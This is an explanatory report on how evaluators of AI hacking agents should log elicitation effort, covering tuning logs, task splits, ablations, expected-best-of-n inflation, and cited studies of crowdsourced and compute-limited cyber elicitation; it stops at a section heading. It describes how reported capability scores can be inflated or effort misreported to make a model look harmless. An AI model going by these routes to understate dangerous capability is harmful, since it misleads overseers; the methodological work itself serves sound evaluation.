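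The protocol also has researchers report negative results in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Such a record would help outside readers too, since a winning prompt means less if it was the best of 50 rather than the best of three. But UK AISI presents the rule as a way to share knowledge inside the institute, not as a requirement for publication.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March and asked which practices are established and which are still emerging. The guidelines are voluntary and cover agents as well as language models. No final version appears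 to be public, and the international guidance published in July still cites the draft.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's four principles for designing a test are performance optimisation (its term for elicitation), comparability, external validity and cost control. The draft also emphasises documenting test settings and sharing evaluation details, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. An outsider could use a hacking agent's transcripts to see which tools the agent used and where it got stuck, but transcripts of the final runs would not show which prompts the team had already discarded or how many hours it spent on elicitation.

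Princeton University researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, and they used five per task in their own work. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they found that the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task. They also found that agents often coped well with real infrastructure faults but could fail when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

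Both findings affect how to read a tuning log. If each prompt version ran only once, a gain from one version to the next may be luck. A version can also do better on one set of tasks because its wording happens to match those tasks, without being a better prompt in general.

### A log of every iteration and three sets of tasks

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most explicit instructions for documenting how a test was tuned. In its July 2026 best practice document, it recommends that evaluators who refine a test iteratively record what they changed in each iteration, why, and how it affected the results. It also recommends that they record the settings they tried and discarded, and the reasons for their final choice, so that others can judge whether the test was fair to the model.

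For the invented study, the first entries in such a log might look like this:

| Change | Reason | Effect on 20 development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Told the model that nobody would answer its questions | Failed attempts ended with requests for instructions | From 6 solved to 8 |
| Added a decompiler | The model used up its budget reading machine code | From 8 solved to 11 |

These entries would take a few minutes to write, and they give a reader much more information than the final 52.5%. Gains this small are uncertain, and the Network recommends several trials per task to reduce the uncertainty, balanced against cost. The log also records the effect of each change when the team made it, which may differ from what an ablation would measure in the finished agent, because later changes can make a component more or less useful.

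Evaluators should divide their tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand and reading what the model does.
- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices.
- An evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which the team uses only for the final reported result and does not look at while tuning.

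Other sources call the tuning set the development set and the evaluation set the held-out test set. The Network calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The researchers in the invented study made a version of this mistake when they used the held-out tasks to choose among three prompts. Under the Network's rule, they would have chosen the prompt using the development tasks, then reported its score on the held-out tasks.

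The suggested proportions suit large question sets better than hacking tests. The invented study had 60 tasks, so 20% to 30% would leave 12 to 18 for the final score. With a solve rate near one half, the standard error would be about 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with 8 for the 40 tasks the study used for its final score. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. A team with few tasks could reasonably tune on a smaller share.

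The document also says evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, provider, prompt templates and exact code version. They should label each log as coming from debugging, tuning or the final test. Someone could later use those labels to count the tuning runs, even if the team kept no separate tally.

For comparisons between models, the Network asks for the same scoring rules for every model. It accepts different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. This also allows evaluators to tune much more for one model than for another, but readers who can see the logs for both models can at least tell when this has happened.

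The Network excludes agent tests from the document's formal scope because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated environments in which agents run. It refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's protocol, among other sources, for agent tests. The clearest official rule on logging iterations was therefore not written for hacking agents. The METR guidelines do cover agents but don't require a log.

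### STREAM's minimum and full credit

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a disclosure standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish with their models, also called system cards or model cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report receives one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report that fully describes a badly designed test can still score well.

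Four criteria bear on elicitation and ablations:

| Subject | Minimum, for partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | State which versions the team tested, whether any was the released one, and which safeguards they had | If the team tested only other versions, estimate how their capability differs from the released model's |
| Safeguards | State which were active and whether the team tried to get around them | Describe how rigorous those attempts were, for example in time spent, or explain why there were none |
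| Elicitation techniques | Briefly describe the prompts and sampling, and state which tools and scaffold the team used | Give a high degree of detail, including how the team designed the prompts, examples if possible, resource limits and sampling settings |
| Ablations | Report results under major safety-relevant variations, or state that there were none | Give summary statistics for the variations, or explain why there were none |

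For agents, the minimum also includes a description of the scaffold or how the team developed it, and of their tools and environment. If the scaffold is open source, naming it is enough.

The criterion on safeguards mentions time only as one possible way to show rigour, and the criterion on elicitation techniques doesn't mention it at all. The sample text for the elicitation criterion is much more specific. An imaginary developer reports that six full-time researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks, outside specialists spent 120 person-hours on adversarial prompts, and domain experts gave 40 hours of advice. That is about 2,080 hours in total, assuming a 40-hour week. The sample also describes a cycle of testing on a subset of questions, reading the transcripts and varying the prompts, tools and scaffold, but it doesn't give the number of cycles.

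STREAM states that its samples show exemplary reporting and that a report can comply without including everything in them. The researchers in the invented study could earn full credit for elicitation techniques by describing their scaffold, decompiler, token limit, sampling settings and approach to writing prompts. They would not have to report that the work took 70 hours and 12 iterations, or that the first version of the agent solved 30% of the development tasks.

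A developer that ran no ablations still receives full credit on the ablation criterion for explaining why. The explanation saves readers from having to guess whether the team skipped the experiment or left out an unwelcome result. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routine reporting will discourage developers from presenting only the conditions that favour their conclusions.

STREAM's own sample results show how much an acceptable ablation table can leave open:

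| Elicitation | Resource limit | Sampling | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% |
| Additional scaffolding | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% |
| Additional scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% |

The first two rows differ only in scaffolding, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the table doesn't separate the parts of the added scaffolding. Between the second and third rows, both the resource limit and the sampling method change, so the extra 11 points can't be attributed to either one. The table shows that the score depends on the set-up, but measuring how much any one component contributed would require more rows.

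Some details STREAM asks for would be risky to publish about an offensive agent, since a well-tuned prompt or scaffold may help an attacker. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the model report. An evaluator of hacking agents could handle prompts the same way. Engineer-hours and iteration counts would seldom need such protection and take only a sentence to report, so they are among the easiest records to add to a cyber version of the standard.

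No cyber version of STREAM appears to exist yet. McCaslin and colleagues wrote that many of their considerations also apply to cybersecurity and that extending the standard would be relatively straightforward. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent model reports with the standard, which was then at version 1 and limited to chemistry and biology. Developers can apply the existing criteria to a hacking test by analogy, but they can't claim a STREAM grade for it.

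### Plans, audit context and European rules

A report written after the test depends on what the team chooses to remember. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators also write down their plan beforehand. Their protocol divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the team pre-registers its plan by depositing it, publicly or privately, in a repository that records the date. The final report then explains every departure from the plan.

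Medicine and psychology use pre-registration to discourage researchers from reporting only favourable results. Carro and colleagues see the same incentive to report selectively among AI developers, who may choose the benchmarks, comparisons or metrics that make their systems look best. In the invented study, a registered plan to test one prompt on the held-out tasks would have exposed the later switch to three prompts.

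Tuning is hard to plan in detail because each change responds to failures that nobody has seen yet. A team could still register the number of iterations it will allow, the token budget and the rule for choosing the final prompt. PREP-Eval has evaluators document adjustments made after pilot tests, and they can keep the whole plan in a version-control system, which stores a dated record of each version of a file. If the team stored its prompts there too, it would get a history of prompt versions almost automatically.

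The PREP-Eval protocol also includes an inventory of resources, and its project plan may set out a timeline and the resources required. Planned staff time would fit there, although the outline doesn't name engineer-hours. A plan can't replace a log of the time actually spent, since the work may take much longer than expected.

Audit Cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues in 2025, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. According to STREAM's summary, they cover resource constraints, such as computing infrastructure and access to datasets, and arrangements for independent review, such as audit trails and peer review. Reporting resource constraints is especially important when scores are low, because an outside evaluator with limited access or computing may miss a capability that the developer's own team could elicit.

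The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to conduct state-of-the-art model evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question, according to Carro and colleagues. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires these evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the test is meant to measure and not a fault in the set-up, and externally valid if it holds outside the test.

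Reproducibility gives developers a reason to preserve their prompts, scaffold code and settings, because another team can't repeat the test without them. It gives them less reason to record engineer-hours, because anyone with the finished agent can rerun it without knowing whether it took an afternoon or three months to build. Engineer-hours matter for judging what an attacker could build. A reproducible score isn't enough to judge this, because a badly tuned agent can produce the same low score every time.

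### Who asks for which record

The table compares five documents on the four records. All five documents are voluntary, so "required" means only that a team must provide the item to follow the document fully. "Illustrated" means the item appears only in sample text.

| Document | Engineer-hours | Tuning iterations | Prompt versions | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Not requested | Tuning recommended, but no log or count | Not requested | Test of a less-tuned agent recommended if overfitting is suspected |
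| UK AISI, published summary | Not mentioned | Negative results recorded internally | Advice on prompt design | Baseline recommended, ablations not mentioned |
| The Network | Not requested | Recommended, with the change, reason and effect | Recommended, including discarded settings | Not requested |
| STREAM | Illustrated for elicitation, suggested as a measure of attempts to get around safeguards | Illustrated, without a count | Description required, design process needed for full credit | Results required, or a statement that there were none |
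| PREP-Eval | Planned resources recommended, hours not named | Documented changes and deviations required | Not named in the outline | Not named in the outline |

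## What does machine learning research teach about reporting tuning?

Unreported tuning was a problem in machine learning research well before anyone built hacking agents. A neural network has hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. They found that 74% of the papers gave at least some of the best-scoring settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings the team had tried.

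### Equal tuning for old and new methods

By 2017, newer language model designs had beaten the LSTM, a network design from 1997, on standard tests. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested the LSTM against two of them, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search. They gave all three designs the same number of parameters (the values a network learns in training). An automatic tuner then adjusted the learning rate and other hyperparameters until the results appeared to stop improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

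The table shows results for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published score, Penn Treebank | After retuning, Penn Treebank | After retuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, the LSTM, the oldest design, improved by almost 11 points and went from last place to first. The RHN improved by about 3 points and NAS by about 4. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable, so luck in a single run does not explain the new order. They thought the RHN had improved less because its original version had already been tuned more, which is hard to avoid when researchers develop a new design. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, and the LSTM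 and the RHN were level on a third data set.

Settings also transferred poorly between data sets. An LSTM tuned for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, and tuning it on Wikitext-2 improved that to 65.9. This improvement is larger than the LSTM's lead over the RHN. A hacking agent that reuses a prompt from an earlier benchmark may be at a similar disadvantage.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) instead fixed the number of trials when comparing seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images. The team tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters for each variant on each of four image collections. They then retrained the best version of each variant 50 times and reported the mean, which removed most of the luck of a single training run.

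With equal tuning, no variant won on all four collections. One variant, WGAN GP, had the best score on photographs of faces and the worst of the seven on handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues concluded that no variant consistently beat an early version called the non-saturating GAN. Their results are less clear-cut, because another variant, WGAN, had a better mean than the non-saturating GAN on all four collections, by a wide margin on faces and a negligible one on digits.

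They also found that a weaker variant with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Dodge and colleagues derive from this a rule for interpreting comparisons with unequal tuning. If the method with less tuning wins, tuning it more would not change the order, so the result stands. If the method with more tuning wins, the cause could be the method, the tuning or both. In the earlier example of a heavily tuned new model and an untuned old one, the comparison would settle which is better at hacking only if the old model won.

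Giving each model the same number of trials does not make a comparison completely fair. Dodge and colleagues point out that a familiar method benefits from researchers' years of experience in choosing which settings to try, and that this experience is often impossible to measure. Similarly, if a company has built a scaffold around its own models, those models keep an advantage even when an evaluator spends ten hours tuning the scaffold for each model.

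### Differences between identical runs

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, scores can vary widely even when the method stays the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in a run. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the groups differed enough to look like two different algorithms (*t* = −9.09, *p* = 0.0016). Because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, this one split shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference, but it doesn't show how often they do.

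The team also varied settings that papers often left out. On a simulated hopping robot, one algorithm's average score fell from 2,790 to 61 when they enlarged the network that chose its actions. They ran three published implementations of another algorithm with the same hyperparameters and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. An algorithm's name, like a scaffold's, was therefore not enough to identify what the researchers had tested.

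Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only the best few of several runs. Averaging over only a few runs was also common. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) recommends reporting the number of trials with averages and standard deviations, rather than the maximum, and this advice also applies to hacking agents.

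Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used the LSTM result as their main example of failure to identify where a gain came from. They argued that authors often introduced several changes at once and reported only the combined improvement, although sometimes a single change had produced all of it. Reviewers reward technical novelty, so a complicated new design is easier to publish than a better learning rate. The paper is a critique based on selected examples and doesn't measure how common the problem was.

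"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" recommends ablations but describes them as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. Error analysis and tests under changed conditions can also explain a result, and a full set of ablations may take too much compute. Researchers testing a hacking agent therefore have reason to keep the transcripts of failed runs along with any ablation scores.

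### The expected best of several versions

If a team tries several versions of an agent and reports the best score, that score tends to be too high even if no version is better than the others. Dodge and colleagues show how to calculate the expected best score. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gave essentially the same derivation a year earlier.

Let *V* be the score of one trial, and suppose that a team runs *n* independent trials whose scores all follow the same distribution. The best score is at most *v* only if every one of the *n* scores is at most *v*. Because the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

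P(best ≤ *v*) = P(*V* ≤ *v*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The probability that the best score is exactly *v* is the probability that it is at most *v* minus the probability that it is below *v*. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results gives the expected best:

E[best of *n*] = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *v* [P(*V* ≤ *v*)<sup>*n*</sup> − P(*V* < *v*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

For *n* = 1, this is the ordinary mean.

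Suppose an agent has a 0.3 probability of solving each of 40 tasks, whichever prompt it receives. All the prompts are equally good, so prompt tuning achieves nothing. One run solves 12 tasks on average, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Prompt versions tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 36% |
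| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 44% |

A single run has a 12% chance of scoring 40% or more, but the chance that at least one of ten versions does so is 71%. If the team reruns the top-scoring version, its expected score is 30% again. Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, so even a team that tried only three prompts should report that.

The three final prompts in the invented study averaged 46.7% on the held-out tasks. If that were the true solve rate for all three, the expected best score would be about 53%. The published 52.5% is therefore no better than the best score expected by chance from three equally good prompts.

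The example with 40 tasks overstates the effect for most real benchmarks because it gives the agent the same chance of solving every task. If the agent instead always solves 8 tasks, never solves 24, and solves each of the other 8 half the time, its average score is still 30%, but the expected best of ten scores falls from 41% to 35%. A team can measure how much its own scores vary by running one unchanged prompt several times.

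Researchers rarely know the true distribution of scores, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it from trials already run. They estimate P(*V* ≤ *v*) as the share of those trials that scored *v* or less. This gives an expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials run, without extra experiments. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the calculation with separate symbols for the number of trials run and the budget, which were partly confused in the original.

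With this method, Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers, logistic regression and a neural network, over 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. Reporting only the best scores would have hidden this. They also estimated that matching the published score of a question-answering model by random search would take 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper had not reported how the model's settings were found.

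Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. If two trials solved 12 and 14 tasks, the better one solved 14, but the formula gives an expected best of two of 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 14 = 13.5 because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Tang and colleagues offer an unbiased alternative, which a team reporting such a curve for an agent should use, especially with few trials.

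### What a fresh test set and a version count each repair

Testing the chosen prompt on new tasks removes the upward bias. If the team picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts on its development tasks and then runs that prompt once on 40 new tasks, the expected score is 30%, with a standard error of about 7 points. This works only if the team makes its final choice before using the new tasks. If it runs all ten prompts on them and reports the best result, the expected score is 41% again. The three-way task split described earlier prevents this.

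Rerunning the winning setup on the old tasks takes less work than testing it on new ones, and it removes the luck of a single run. Melis and colleagues did this with their best language models and found that the winning scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If all 1,500 settings in their search had been equally good, we would expect the luckiest to be more than three standard deviations ahead, so most of their tuning gain was real. But the team needs new tasks to detect a prompt that works only on the old ones.

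Reporting how many versions were tried helps readers judge a score that was not confirmed on fresh tasks. Suppose a paper reports that an agent improved from 30% to 41% on 40 tasks. The gain is less convincing if 41% was the best of ten prompts, because ten equally good prompts could have produced it by chance. Readers still can't work out the best prompt's true solve rate from the count alone, because the prompts may really have differed. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) states that no estimator can recover the true value of the best option from noisy scores without bias in every case.

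Even with a fresh test, the count helps a reader judge how much work an attacker would need to reach the same score.

### Why the formula fails for agent tuning

The formula assumes that researchers pick settings at random, without looking at earlier results. But people who tune a hacking agent choose each change in response to earlier failures. Each version keeps most of the previous version's text, and a competent team's later versions tend to be better. The trials are therefore neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution.

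The formula gives a misleading result for the development scores in the invented study, which rose from 30% to 40%, 55%, 65% and finally 70%. For a team with time for only one trial, it gives an expected result of 52%, the mean of the five scores. The first trial actually scored 30%, because nobody had yet thought of the decompiler or found the crashed machine.

The calculation still has some uses for agents. A team can run one fixed prompt many times and work out the expected best of any smaller number of attempts, provided the runs don't affect one another. It can do the same with randomly generated prompts. For hand-tuned versions, a calculation that assumes the prompts are equally good gives a rough idea of how much of a gain might be luck. The estimate is rough because hand-tuned versions often fail on the same tasks, and because a team may stop tuning as soon as it gets a high score.

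Dodge and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible way of choosing settings, because different people make different decisions. They recommend that authors report how they chose their settings, including when they did it by hand. For an agent, the iteration log described earlier provides this record. Reducing it to one expected-best curve would discard the order of the changes, which shows how the team reached its result.

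### What the checklists ask, and whether they changed practice

In 2019, NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, made a reproducibility checklist part of paper submission, as Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). It included items on hyperparameters and on results from multiple experiments. Language-processing conferences introduced their own version in 2020, based partly on the checklist in *Show Your Work*. According to Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, that version asked whether a paper included:

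- the range the authors considered for each hyperparameter
- the number of search trials
- the method of choosing the values, with manual tuning as one example
- summary statistics of the results, such as the mean and variance

Some conferences also asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. Authors had to complete the form, but they could answer "no" to any item and still submit the paper.

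Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 completed forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with the 50 papers from 2018, and 8 of the 10 items covered by both appeared more often after the checklist was introduced. This suggests an improvement but doesn't show how large it was, because researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures are what authors claimed about their own papers. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but only 27.7% did so with confirmation from at least one reviewer.

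Papers with more "yes" answers on the forms were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend predicted, perhaps because some authors ticked every box without checking. In about 77% of responses at two of the conferences, reviewers rated the checklist somewhat or very useful. But reporting rates barely changed from one conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stopped.

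The main language-processing conferences, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), now use a broader form called the Responsible NLP Checklist. In the 2026 version, question C2 asks whether the authors discussed their experimental set-up, including the hyperparameter search and the best values found. Question C3 asks whether they reported descriptive statistics and made clear whether a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. C3 directly addresses the selection of results, but C2 no longer asks separately for the number of trials, so authors could answer "yes" without saying whether they tried five settings or 500.

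A completed form can omit what kind of result a paper reports, even when the paper includes experiments. In *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form for their paper on a new data set, De Lima and Yang (2026) answered "yes" to C2 and pointed to a section of the paper and the shared code. They marked C3 as not applicable without explanation, so a reader would have to check the paper itself.

In 2025, EMNLP published the completed checklist forms for its accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) used them to study the explanations as well as the answers. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure, since a short explanation such as "we ran each experiment once" can be clear. Contradictions are a stronger sign of carelessness, and 281 of the 1,809 main-track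 forms (15.5%) contained at least one. For example, a form might deny that the authors had created or used any data or code and then describe its documentation. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of 6% for all forms.

Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about experiments than to questions about ethics and risk, and they explained a "no" more fully when the question was about experiments. Jinnath and Zhao had no earlier forms of the same kind to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether the checklist improved reporting. They recommend that the form reject empty explanations and disable follow-up questions that don't apply.

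A checklist written around hyperparameters can also miss the tuning of hacking agents. Magnusson and colleagues found that 22% of submissions marked every hyperparameter question as not applicable, and some authors explained that they had not trained a model. Agent evaluators often don't train one either, so they could give the same answer after weeks of work on a prompt, unless the checklist specifically covers prompts, tools and scaffold settings.

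## How can human effort on an agent be measured and logged?

A team could record the engineer-hours it put into an agent, the tuning iterations, the prompt versions, the number of tasks it inspected, and the compute it used for tuning. Each measure misses part of the work, and a team can make any of them misleading even when the numbers it reports are accurate.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How a team could misreport it |
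|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours, split by skill | How much skilled labour the team put in | Work by outsiders or by an AI system | Count the time spent writing code but not the time spent reading transcripts |
| Tuning iterations | How many chances the team had to fit the agent to the tasks | How large each change was | Make five changes before a rerun and count them as one iteration |
| Prompt versions | Which text produced which score | Changes to tools and settings | Count only the versions that ran on every task |
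| Tasks inspected | How much the team knew about the tasks while tuning | What its members already knew about similar tasks | Leave out tasks that someone read without changing anything afterwards |
| Tuning compute | Automated searches and repeated runs | Human judgement | Leave out failed runs, or the model calls that wrote the changes |

### Hours and inherited scaffolds

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives engineer-hours for two agents that reached the same score, one after about 500 hours and the other after 17. The paper, from Palisade Research, tests whether outside teams competing for prizes can bring out abilities that a single in-house team might miss. In March 2025, Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, held a 48-hour event with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering and a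 $7,500 prize pool. Six AI teams ran seven agents, and some of them also entered a larger competition with 62 challenges a week later.

| Agent | How the team built it | First event, of 20 | Second event, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Own scaffold, about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | Modified existing agents, 17 hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Off-the-shelf product with a CTF prompt, hours not given | 19 | 5 |
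| Palisade's React&Plan | Agent from Palisade's earlier research, hours not given | 14 | 2 |

The first event doesn't show that 17 hours of work were as useful as 500. With 19 of 20 challenges solved, a better scaffold had almost no room to score higher. Imperturbable's developer started from EnIGMA, an academic hacking agent, and Claude Code. The 17 hours include his own additions, such as prompts that discouraged the model from guessing flags, but not the work other people had put into those two products. CAI's developers also intended their scaffold for bug bounties (payments for reporting vulnerabilities), so attributing all 500 hours to the 20 challenges would overstate the effort spent on them.

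CAI's lead appeared at the second event, where about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with remote machines. Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. The agent descriptions don't include which model each agent used, so differences between models could explain part of the gap between 20 and 5.

When a team builds on an existing scaffold, the log should give the scaffold's name and exact version and count only the team's own hours. If the scaffold is public, those hours are a fair guide to the work an attacker would still have to do, since the attacker can download it too. An attacker would have to rebuild a private scaffold, so the team should also estimate the hours that went into building it.

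The results of crowdsourcing are mixed. Palisade had set the difficulty of the first event so that React&Plan would solve about half the challenges. Outside teams did much better than that, but so did Palisade's own Claude Code entry. At the second event, the outside agent was clearly ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives other evidence that outsiders find abilities that developers miss. Third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment tests had measured.

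The prize money is a poor measure of effort. At $50 an hour, CAI's 500 hours would have cost $25,000, more than three times the prize pool. The teams therefore had other reasons to take part, and another organiser can't count on the same response. Palisade invited nine offensive-security startups, and none accepted.

Calendar time is also an ambiguous measure of effort. Petrov and Volkov report that Palisade reached 92% on InterCode-CTF with GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation. Five weeks of full-time work is 200 hours for one person but 800 hours for four people, the number of authors on the original paper.

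### One expert hour or twenty novice hours

In the invented study, a novice might have read transcripts for 20 hours without noticing that the agent needed a decompiler. If one expert hour and 20 novice hours are logged only as a total of 21, a reader can't see that the result depended on a scarce skill.

Converting expert hours into novice hours requires a conversion rate, which changes as models improve. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI systems of April 2026 made offensive work much more accessible, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier study, also from RAND, participants generally struggled even with AI help, which had no statistically significant effect. A conversion rate from 2025 would therefore overstate how many novice hours an expert hour equals in 2026, at least for some tasks.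 Reporting the hours for each skill separately is safer, as the sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* does for outside experts. That wording also separates work shared by all of a developer's tests from 12 hours spent on one of them.

The log should have a separate entry for help that people give during a run. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI agents took part in 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 Hack The Box competition, and that they appeared most often alongside strong human players. Such a team's score measures people and agents working together. If an engineer gives an agent even one hint during a test, the log should mark that run, because the agent did not complete it alone.

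Developers and vendors also have reasons to misreport the hours people spent on an agent. A developer who wants to show that a model is harmless benefits from overstating them, because a low score after a lot of work looks reassuring, while a company selling a hacking agent benefits from understating them.

### Iterations, versions and inspected tasks

Run logs and version-control software can count iterations and prompt versions with little extra work, but a bare count doesn't distinguish large changes from small ones. In the invented study, a one-line addition to the prompt and a new decompiler each count as one iteration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers for evaluations that distinguish major changes, additions and bug fixes. The same scheme would suit prompts. A rewrite would change version 1.4.2 to 2.0.0, while a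 corrected typo would change it to 1.4.3.

To count inspected tasks, researchers first need to define "inspected". They learn least about a task from knowing only that the agent failed it, more from reading the transcript, and most from reading a published solution. They can count these three cases separately in a log.

No count of the effort spent on an agent includes the engineer's earlier experience. Human players at Palisade's first event attributed their speed to knowing the standard techniques for that kind of challenge. An engineer who knows the same techniques can write useful instructions for a task without ever having looked at it.

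### Improving an agent on a fixed compute budget

Computing is easier to measure than labour, and a study can set a limit on it in advance. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours of computing on one H100, an AI processor, which cost less than $36 to rent. The study ruled out stronger models and outside knowledge because they would make it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model being tested.

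The agent combined an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, with an existing scaffold for CTFs. The team removed 10 unsolvable tasks from InterCode-CTF and divided the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. Then it tried five ways to improve the agent:

| Method | Cost, or what 8 GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt with nothing changed | Up to 33 attempts, with 20 rounds of interaction each |
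| Allow more rounds in a single attempt | 2.53 GPU-hours for 40 rounds, after which the score stopped rising |
| Have the model rewrite the prompt for a task after each failure | Up to 15 rewrites |
| Train the model on its own successful runs | 7.1 GPU-hours, of which 4.3 for the training itself |
| Have the model redesign the agent's workflow | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign, plus 1.33 for the final test |

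The unmodified agent solved a test task on a single attempt 58% of the time. Rewriting the prompt after each failure raised that rate the most, by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

Part of this gain comes from having more attempts. The baseline is the average for one attempt, while the improved agent gets credit for a task if any of its attempts succeeds. Repeated attempts with an unchanged prompt are a fairer comparison, and rewriting the prompt still did better than that. An attacker also needs a target that allows many attempts, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, rather than a login page that locks the account after a few failures. For targets that allow only one attempt, Wei and colleagues found that a small budget brought much less improvement.

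The 8 GPU-hours don't include the human work of building the original scaffold, writing the instructions for revising a prompt, and finding the unsolvable tasks. The $36 is therefore what an attacker who already has the software would pay. That assumption is realistic here because the team published its code.

A compute figure can also show whether a developer tested as thoroughly as an attacker might prepare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on this. It gave one policy 75% for linking elicitation to attackers' resources, and noted that the policy could give more detail on those resources and on the amount of compute used for fine-tuning.

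### Prompts and scaffolds written by an AI system

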